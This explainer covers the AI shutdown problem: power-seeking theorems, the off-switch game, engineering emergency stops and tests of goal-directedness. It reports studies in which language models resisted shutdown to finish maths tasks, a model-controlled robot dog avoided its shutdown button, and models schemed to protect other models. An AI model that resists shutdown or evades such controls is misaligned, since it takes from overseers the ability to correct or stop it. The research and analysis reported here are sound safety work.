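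In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt demands too much and would probably fail. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would only delay the milk. He then considers an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and finds no better than even odds that it will choose to promote its own survival. He does find a bias towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later.

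Thorstad (2026) adds in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that staying on might serve one goal but conflict with another. The crate robot's planner avoids the supervisor because its objective contains only crate 7. A suitable second goal would change its route, but somebody has to add that goal and give it enough weight.

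### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalized part of the argument mathematically. It represents the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a terminal state, which no action can leave.

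The theorems rely on counting, which *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player at once, the player survives to reach a cherry, or the player survives to reach an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
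|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Surviving is best in four cases out of six, although none of the assignments includes survival. If a machine can reach *k* different endings by staying on, plus one by shutting down, then shutdown is best in only 1/(*k* + 1) of the assignments, or one in ten when *k* is nine.

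Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. For any reward function, among all the ways to rearrange its numbers among the states, at least as many favour ending up somewhere other than shutdown as favour shutdown. They define power as the average, over many reward functions, of the reward an agent could obtain from a state. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in either has a power of 2/3, since it can take the better one.

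Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. This holds for "most" rewards in the sense that it holds for most rearrangements of a reward's values. Engineers do not choose among those rearrangements at random, and the researchers acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. The theorem also applies only to optimal policies in a world the agent can observe completely. It averages reward over unlimited time, so rewards collected along the way have no effect, and it fits a robot with a permanent job better than one with a single crate to deliver.

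A more basic objection is that a real system need not maximise anything. A robot trained by reward may keep no copy of the reward. Gallow asks why a machine could not play chess or direct air traffic without wanting to, since most technology works without wanting anything. Turner and Tadepalli accept that trained systems need not pursue their reward, and extend the theorem to any "retargetable" decision-maker, one whose choice moves from one outcome to another when somebody changes its settings in the right way. One of their examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost only if the number is 1. It maximises nothing, but it survives under five of its six settings. The theorem doesn't cover a program that chooses the ghost under every setting, because that program is not retargetable.

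This answers the objection that only maximisers avoid shutdown, but it still counts settings without showing which ones training will produce. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to fill this gap by assuming, roughly, that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad finds this implausible. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time will probably not steal it, because they have learned about theft from other cases. The number of other things they could do with the snake hardly affects the odds. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also apply what they have learned to new situations.

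The behavior of an agent trained on the CoinRun game suggests that the truth lies between these positions. The agent applied what it had learned, but it had learned the wrong thing. Its error was systematic: it ran to the place where the coin had always been. To predict whether a trained robot will accept being stopped, we therefore need to know how its training handled stops, which we cannot learn by counting possible rewards.

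### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep machines subservient. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a robot would have a reason to let people switch it off. Nate Soares and colleagues had studied the question a year earlier by adjusting the value a robot places on being shut down, but they could at best make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

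The new proposal made the robot uncertain about its objective. Its task is to do what is best for a person, but it has only an estimate of what that is. It can bypass the person and act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the crate robot is considering whether to push crate 4 aside. If the push does no harm, it is worth +10 to the owner. If it blocks something important, it is worth −10. The robot gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Acting at once is worth

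0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2,

and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who always judges correctly, the good push goes ahead and the bad one does not, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is the robot's best choice even though it expects the push to be good. If the person presses the switch, the robot has avoided a push that would have lowered the measure it was trying to maximise.

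Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the push is good or bad. A good push goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

| Person's error rate | Waiting | Acting at once | Switching off | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Wait |
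| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Wait |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Wait or act |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Act |

Once *e* exceeds 0.4, the robot does better by acting without permission. At 0.5 the person's decision carries no information about the push, so waiting for it amounts to letting a coin toss decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random stop like this to a lightning strike.

A general formula shows where the 0.4 comes from. If *p* is the robot's probability that the push is good, waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1). Waiting is better than acting when

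*e* < 1 − *p*.

In this example, the robot waits only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. At *p* = 0.99, the person's error rate must be below 1%. A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting, and loses by it whenever the person might be wrong. If it is certain that the push is good, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10(1 − *e*). If it is certain that the push is bad, it can switch itself off for 0, while waiting is worth −10*e*.

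Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If *U* is the value of the action, the person allows it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)),

where a larger *β* means a less reliable person. With *β* = 5, the error rate is about 12% for a push worth ±10 and 45% for one worth ±1. A robot with the same 60% confidence would therefore ask about the important push and go ahead with the trivial one, which is roughly how a sensible employee behaves.

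Sometimes a robot probably should not defer to a person. The researchers imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it is supposed to do, and a toddler would hardly understand a fault in its driving, so showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. But the same calculation would also lead a robot that is wrongly sure of itself not to defer, which makes an overconfident robot hard to correct. A designer who makes the robot less confident than the evidence justifies makes it less useful, because it will choose its actions badly. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

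The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the objective only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information might do better to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similarly limited result for people who make mistakes. It proves that the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but not that uncertainty is enough.

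### Russell's proposal and its critics

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, drew the wider conclusion that machines should pursue people's objectives while remaining "necessarily uncertain as to what they are". Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people instead specify an objective and the machine optimises it. He compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he had asked for. Wiener had advised people to make certain that they put the right purpose into the machine, whereas Russell's proposal assumes that they will often fail to do so.

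The philosophers Ava Thomas Wright and Jacob Sparks welcome the change but think it does not go far enough. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (2023), they argue that Russell adds uncertainty mainly to get the desired behaviour, without making clear what kind of uncertainty he needs. A machine could also perfectly serve wishes that are pointless or bad. Wright and Sparks want machines that can assess whether an end is worth pursuing. This might produce better decisions, but it makes shutdown harder to guarantee, because such a machine could conclude that the person at the switch has chosen the wrong end.

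The formula *e* < 1 − *p* suggests another difficulty. A robot that watches its owner for years should become more confident about what the owner wants. As *p* rises, the robot will defer only to a more reliable person, so its incentive to defer may fade as it becomes more capable. This does little harm if the robot's confidence is justified, but if a flaw in its learning has made it confident and mistaken, the switch no longer protects people when they need it.

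The off-switch game requires a robot that assigns probabilities to what people might want and updates them when somebody reaches for the switch. A vision-language-action model has no such probabilities that engineers can inspect. Engineers can train the model to stop when asked, but the evidence that it will stop then comes from tests, not from the theorem.

In another approach, which builds on work by Elliott Thornley, Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run. Thorstad reports that in simple grid worlds, their agents chose among the available run lengths almost at random, but collected nearly as many coins as possible within the length they got. He objects that such agents collect less overall. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5 coins instead of 100. Thorstad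 calls such a loss a safety tax, and questions whether the evidence that AI systems resist shutdown is strong enough to justify it.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Most of that evidence comes from language models working alone on a computer. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026, Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR)) reports the largest experiment, with more than 100,000 trials across 13 models. Each model solved a series of simple maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a notice warned that the next request would shut down the machine. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown and so went on to later problems.

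OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it, according to Thorstad's account of the study. When the user's message told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if this interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered the rate to 2%.

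Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the text a developer supplies before the user's message. In the worst combination of model and prompt, the model interfered 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction (95% confidence interval: 96% to 98%), but rates differed greatly between models.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates why this happens, using a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, run 1,000 times for each version of the prompt. The team used a stricter measure than Schlatter and colleagues, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down. Even looking around first counted as a failure.

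| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Maths task, no advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown notice appears | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original prompt, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

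The model's written reasoning suggested a conflict between two orders. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance instruction, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. In many of these runs it also wrote that the notice might be part of the puzzle. With the clarified prompts, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempts to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. A small replication, BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, found that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with the original prompt from Palisade Research, the group behind the TMLR study. It resisted in none of 100 runs with prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's.

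These results count against the idea that the models value their own survival. If they did, the warning about a replacement should have made some difference. The results fit Omohundro and Bostrom's argument rather well, in which a machine stays on because it has something left to do, even if it has no wish to survive. The model resisted while the maths was unfinished, and complied once it had submitted its answers or the prompt had ranked the maths below the shutdown. A commenter on the Google DeepMind report argued similarly that the models had followed instrumental reasoning until a stronger instruction overrode it. Another replied that this was a narrow case tied to the task and didn't show a general tendency to stay on.

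The practical danger remains under either description, because owners will not always think to rank a shutdown above the task. Google DeepMind's researchers do not claim that their wording would work in other settings. Zero failures in 1,000 runs also cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would matter for a robot that people stop several times a day. Thorstad makes the opposite complaint, that a maths test in which nobody is harmed is weak evidence about what a model would do when its actions threatened a catastrophe.

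The task explanation fits less well with experiments in which one model can prevent another's shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz saw models protect each other even when the prompt did not stress the importance of the goal. A Google DeepMind team had found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when such emphasis was removed. The reason models protect each other is unclear and may depend on details of the test.

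### A robot dog with a red button

In February 2026 Palisade Research reported that it had also tried its test on a robot. A language model received images from a four-legged robot's camera and sent it movement commands. The model's task was to patrol a room. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action. A person pressed it during the patrol.

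| Trials | Instruction to allow shutdown | Model interfered |
|---|---|---|
| Physical robot | No | 3 of 10 |
| Simulation | No | 52 of 100 |
| Simulation | Yes | 2 of 100 |

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, by Palisade Research, reports the first two results, and a thread that Palisade posted on 12 February reports the third. Three out of ten trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the physical robot may have behaved just as the simulated one did. The experiment does show that the behaviour is not confined to maths problems. It also shows that the instruction helps a lot, although two failures in a hundred would be far too many for a safety device.

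The red button could fail because it worked through software that the model could affect. Factories have long avoided this weakness by giving the stop button its own circuit.

### The emergency stop

In a typical design, a small current runs through the emergency stop button and holds a power switch closed. Pressing the button interrupts the current, so the switch springs open and cuts power to the motors. Brakes that need electricity to stay open then clamp shut. A broken wire has the same effect as pressing the button, so the most likely faults stop the machine. The planner may go on computing a route to dock B, but the motors have no power to turn the wheels.

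ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for industrial robots, requires an emergency stop as well as a protective stop, which pauses the robot when, for example, somebody steps into its work area. The emergency stop must take precedence over all the robot's other controls and stay in force until a person resets it by hand. The reset may permit a restart but must not cause one. The standard's 2011 edition also required, by default, that no single fault in the safety controls should disable them. Designers may use electronics and software in the stop circuit if these meet the requirements for safety equipment and the program pursuing the objective cannot overrule the circuit.

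An emergency stop, like a protective stop, may leave the objective in place, so the supervisor also has to cancel the order for crate 7.

A separate circuit also doesn't make the button easier to reach. The robot that took the back aisle never touched its off switch but stayed away from the person who would have used it. A robot could also keep people from a wall-mounted button by pushing a crate in front of it, even by accident. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, writing about AI that controls machines, warn that having a body may make a system much harder to shut off. Owners can reduce the risk by carrying a wireless stop and setting the robot to halt whenever it loses the signal.

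Cutting the power can hurt someone. An arm may drop what it is holding, and a car that stops suddenly in the fast lane may cause a crash. A humanoid without power falls over. If its weight is one metre above the floor, a lean of 1 degree grows to 30 degrees in about 1.3 seconds, by the formula used earlier, so anyone standing beside it has little time to get out of the way.

The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine comes to rest under control, then removes it. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has stopped, and does not qualify as an emergency stop under the standards. A wheeled crate robot can usually use category 0 if its brakes work without power. A humanoid needs something closer to category 1, so that it has time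 to kneel or put down its load before the power is cut.

A controlled stop makes the person depend on software again, because software has to work out how the robot should kneel. Engineers can give this job to a small, separate controller that has no information about crates or docks and can make only a few movements. A timer outside that controller can then cut the power after a fixed number of seconds, even if the robot is still standing.

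## 2018–2026: tests of whether a machine pursues a goal

To predict whether a robot will avoid its off switch, an engineer has to know whether it has an objective that being stopped would keep it from achieving. The crate robot stores its objective in memory, where the engineer can read it. A trained network may not contain a readable objective, and a machine can seem to pursue a result while following a rule that doesn't include that result. Since 2018, researchers have developed formal tests to distinguish machines that pursue a goal from those that only seem to.

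Most of these tests draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's construction, while someone taking the intentional stance attributes beliefs and desires to it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes Dennett's description of the intentional stance as "treating it as if it were a rational agent". Hardly anyone can trace the currents in a chess computer, but a player who assumes that it wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett thought people were justified in attributing a goal to a thing if this helped them predict its behaviour.

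### A robot that shoots at blue things

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a 2011 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, describes an imaginary robot that people would misunderstand if they took the intentional stance toward it. The robot rolls forward, sweeps the scene with a camera and fires a laser at any part of the picture that is blue enough. Anyone watching would conclude that its purpose is to eliminate blue objects.

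Suppose the robot is put in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. Every time it enters the room, it ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, with no effect. If it is then fitted with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it doesn't resist the lens or correct for it, and starts shooting at yellow things. Alexander also adds a module with human-level intelligence that can observe the robot's actions but not control them. The module would understand that the laser was hitting the wrong objects, but the laser would keep firing. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Its designers may have wanted to reduce the amount of blue, but their program contains only a rule about when to shoot.

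The hologram rules out the goal of having less blue in the world, but the robot could still have a smaller goal, such as hitting whatever looks blue to the camera. It pursues that goal in a modest way, since its laser follows a blue object that moves. Alexander regarded such revisions of the goal as overfitting, like bending a curve to pass through every point on a graph. His objection is fair if the revised goal is a list of exceptions for holograms and lenses. "Hit whatever looks blue" needs no exceptions, but it does little more than restate the program.

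In the comments, Wei Dai proposed a second robot with the same behaviour. It represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that a shot will change a cell's colour, and gives blue cells a negative value. This robot fires because of the effect it predicts. If its model included the fact that holograms stay blue when shot, it would have no reason to keep shooting them. But its objective concerns the cells in its grid, so, as another commenter pointed out, it could also reduce the blue by tampering with its own camera.

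An engineer who can't tell the two robots apart by watching them can look inside each one, work out which theory of the robot predicts its moves better, or change what its actions do and see whether it starts to act differently.

### Looking inside

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) defines an agent by four components that an inspector can look for, (*G*, Π, *M*, *E*). *G* is a specification of the goal, which may be incomplete or change over time. Π is a policy generator, which works out courses of action while the system is running. *M* is memory that lasts from one interaction to the next, and *E* is the interface through which the agent observes and acts.

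| | Goal | How it arrives at its actions | Memory | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught arm | None | Replays a recording | The recording | Joint sensors, motors, gripper |
| Blue-shooting robot | None | Applies one fixed rule | None | Camera, wheels, laser |
| Crate robot | "Crate 7 at dock B" | Plans, using descriptions of actions that engineers wrote | Map and crate positions | Camera, wheels, gripper |
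| Language model directing a robot | A request in words | Works out steps for which nobody wrote a model | Record of the steps so far | Cameras, motor commands |

Foster places systems on a scale that runs from fixed procedures through planners to open-ended policy generators, and reserves the word "agency" for the far end. He explicitly excludes a robot on a predefined trajectory and a language model that keeps no memory between requests. The crate robot falls slightly short because it searches within a model that its engineers supplied. This standard suits Foster's purpose of identifying software that existing methods of control can't handle, but it is too strict for testing whether a robot has an objective, since the crate robot plainly has one.

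Foster offers the four parts as a conceptual scheme and leaves open how to measure them. A stored goal also may not affect what a robot does, since robots trained on recordings can hold an instruction and ignore it. In a neural network, it is unclear where to look for a goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then trained other programs to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, but these did no better than guessing. Their explanation is that many different settings of the weights can serve the same goal, so no particular pattern marks it.

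The experiment tackles a hard version of the problem because it looks for one signature across separately trained networks. Researchers have had more success studying the activity inside a single network as it works on a task. But Rajcic and Søgaard have a second argument, which better equipment would not answer. A mouse may search for cheese when it has learned only to look for something yellow. An inspector who read its brain perfectly would find "yellow", but would also need to know which things around the mouse are yellow to learn that it ends up with cheese.

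### Comparing predictions

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's stances into rival theories of a machine's behaviour, which can be compared without examining its internals. A device theory maps what the machine senses to what it does, while an agent theory assumes a goal and predicts actions that serve it. Each theory assigns a probability to every action, so an observer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far the observed actions should shift their belief from one theory to the other.

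Suppose a robot can move north, south, east or west on a floor of squares. Dock B takes up the whole north wall, and every morning the robot has driven straight north to it. According to the stored-motions theory, the robot is replaying a recording of moves north. According to the goal theory, it takes the shortest route to dock B. Under each theory, the predicted move has a probability of 0.9, and the other three moves split the remaining 0.1 equally, about 0.033 each.

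On the familiar route, both theories predict that the robot will go north every time, so repeating the trial would not favour either. The tester then puts a barrier across the floor, with a gap two squares to the east.

| Robot's move | Stored motions predict | Goal predicts | Probability if stored motions | Probability if goal | Factor in favour of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, up to the barrier | North | North | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
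| East | North | East | 0.033 | 0.9 | 27 |
| East | North | East | 0.033 | 0.9 | 27 |
| North, through the gap | North | North | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

The two moves east favour the goal theory by 27 × 27 = 729 to 1. An observer who began with even odds should be 99.9% sure of the goal theory. An observer who began by thinking stored motions a thousand times more likely should still lean slightly towards stored motions, by 1,000 to 729. A third move of the same kind would make that observer about 95% sure of the goal theory.

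These odds favor the goal theory only over the one rival it was compared with. A device that turns right at any obstacle and then keeps going would also have moved east twice. Its behavior would differ from the goal theory's prediction at the gap, where it would continue east. A fair test therefore has to compare the goal theory with a wide range of devices.

Orseau and colleagues did this in a small simulated world with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last move. There are six possible things in front and four possible last moves, which makes 24 situations. With four possible responses to each, there are 4²⁴ possible devices, or nearly 300 trillion. Each agent pursues one of the four balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The program averages over all the devices and agents, starting from even odds between the two. The table gives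 the results as approximate odds.

| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Following the walls | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

Reaching the blue balloon by a poor route is stronger evidence of a goal than going straight to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a simple reaction is unlikely to get there. Impressions are not reliable evidence of a goal. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the wall-follower's path far better than any of the four goals does, although an onlooker might say that the machine wants to avoid walls.

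The result also depends on which agent theories are included. On another path, the system headed for the magenta balloon and then turned away to the green one. A theory with one fixed goal did worse than the device theories, while a theory that allowed a change of goal did much better. Similarly, an observer who did not know that managers could redirect the crate robot might conclude that it had no goal when it was following new orders.

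This test can count a machine as an agent even if it has no stored goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the AlphaGo network that proposes moves in the game of Go. By itself, the network only reacts to the position on the board. Describing how it reacts would take an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple. A falling stone does not count as an agent, because a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola.

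### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make two objections to Orseau's method in *Discovering Agents*. First, an observer who only compares what a stone does with what would best stop the water in a pipe might conclude that the stone has a goal, if it happens to be exactly the right size to block the pipe. Second, a machine with a single yes-or-no choice produces too little behaviour for any theory to summarise.

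Their own criterion is that agents "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way". A profit-maximising firm will change its price if it learns that its customers have become more price-sensitive, whereas the stone will not change size if somebody widens the pipe.

Their worked example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

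*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The experimenter can change the ice or the cheese and let the mouse learn about the change over many trials.

| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | A mouse that seeks cheese chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
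| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse with a mere habit of turning right would choose right in all four rows.

Kenton and colleagues draw this as a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. The ordinary diagram is

choice → position → cheese.

They then add a "mechanism" for each item: the rule by which the mouse chooses, the slipperiness of the ice, and the rule that places the cheese. For the cheese-seeking mouse, the experiments reveal two more arrows:

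slipperiness of the ice → rule for choosing ← placing of the cheese.

These two arrows run from the consequences of the choice back to the way the mouse chooses, which makes the mouse an agent. Nothing travels backwards in time, because the mouse learned about the consequences in earlier trials. Neither arrow appears for the mouse with the habit.

The diagram also separates ends from means. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse stands, a cheese-seeking mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The cheese counts as the goal because the diagram contains nothing that the cheese could be a means to. If the experimenter had included hunger, the cheese might have turned out to be a means as well.

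This criterion is stricter than the test from 1943, which a homing torpedo passes by following a moving target. If somebody reverses the connection to the rudder, the torpedo still turns by half its error, but in the wrong direction, so an error of 20 degrees grows to 30 and then 45. It cannot discover that its actions now have the opposite effect. A thermostat fails in the same way if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. The crate robot meets the criterion for any change that its software can learn about. If its camera shows that the command for a left turn now produces a right turn, and the software corrects the world model, the planner will choose different commands.

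Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with its designers is, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. Similarly, a trained policy is generally not an agent, while the training process that produced it is. The CoinRun experiments fit this conclusion well. The trained policy did not adapt when researchers moved the coin, but moving it in some of the training levels led to a different policy. The blue-shooting robot fits too, since its programmers would have written a different program for a world full of holograms. The conclusion is close to Hans Jonas's view that the torpedo's purpose belongs to somebody else, but it rests on an experimental test, which would give a different result for a machine that relearns the effects of its own actions.

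The method can reveal influence that a designer overlooked. Earlier researchers had proposed a recommendation system that would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, to remove any incentive to change what real users think. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers would probably fit such a model to records of past clicks. If people began to react differently to what they were shown, the predictions would change, and the recommendations with them. The system would then adapt to its own effect on people's opinions, which the original diagram seemed to exclude.

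The proof that the method finds the right diagram relies on strong assumptions. The experimenter must choose the variables and be able to change each mechanism at will, and the agents must respond in the best possible way to every change. Real machines respond imperfectly. The method also gives only a yes-or-no answer.

### Measuring how far a goal explains behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replaced the yes-or-no test of whether a system pursues a goal with a numerical measure. It is based on how much better an observer can predict the system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

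A goal alone doesn't predict anything exact, because a system may pursue it well or badly. For each level of success, the researchers therefore take the most random policy that achieves it, which adds no assumption beyond the goal and the level of skill. This is the principle of maximum entropy, entropy being a measure of randomness. For a single choice, such a policy picks action *d* in situation *s* with probability

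*π*_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(*β* *U*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(*β* *U*(*d*′, *s*)),

where *U* is the expected value of the action and the sum covers all available actions. At *β* = 0 the choice is random, and as *β* grows the policy picks the best action more and more reliably. If there are *n* actions, the maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of the system is

MEG = max over *β* of the average of [log *π*_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)],

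where the average is over what the system really does. For a series of choices, the terms add up.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1. The best-fitting *β* is log 2, or about 0.69, which predicts exactly 80%. The score is then

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that goes to it 80% of the time, because the goal predicts its moves equally well with a negative *β*. Doubling all the values does not change the score, and the score is always 0 for a goal the system cannot affect.

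MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated agent that had to cross a windy grid beside a cliff. The more often the agent moved at random, the lower it scored. When they enlarged the target area, which made the task easier, the score for that target also fell, even though the agent behaved perfectly, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. When the program searched for the best-fitting goal itself, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, and the goal of reaching those squares predicted its path better than the goal it had been given.

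The measure depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. Any machine that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed with respect to its own actions, if "doing exactly that" counts as a goal. The researchers therefore warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes. An observer who leaves out the variable that the system's goal concerns may compute a score that is far too low.

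The score also applies only to the circumstances in which researchers measured it. On the training levels of CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" would earn the same score. A taught arm that happens to take the best path to the dock scores as highly as a planner until somebody moves the crate. To calculate the score, researchers need access to the environment so that they can try other policies there, and the calculation may take too much computing for anything as complicated as a real warehouse.

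### Block towers and a useless key

Applying such ideas to language models raises another problem, because a model that fails at a task may lack the ability and not the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use the abilities one has for a given goal:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

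In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured that carefully in the larger task. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm and the model's actual towers 16.5 cm, the model would have gained 1.5 cm over random where careful measurement would have gained 2 cm, for a score of 1.5/2 = 0.75.

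Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, and encouraging prompts helped only a little. These models are now several generations old, and the tests excluded "thinking" models, which tended to invent the environment's replies. The distinction between ability and effort is still useful, but a low score alone doesn't establish its cause, because a model quietly pursuing another goal would also get one.

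In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested a model's behaviour and also examined its internal representations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Rotating the maze, reflecting it, or swapping the start with the goal did not significantly change the model's performance. A memorised habit such as "go right" would have failed after these changes.

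The researchers then added a key and a locked door that blocked the way. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves went towards it. When two equally short paths led to the goal, the model took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time. The researchers suspect that it associates keys with progress in games. Even with the useless key present, it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so "reach the goal square" describes its behaviour well, apart from a small systematic error.

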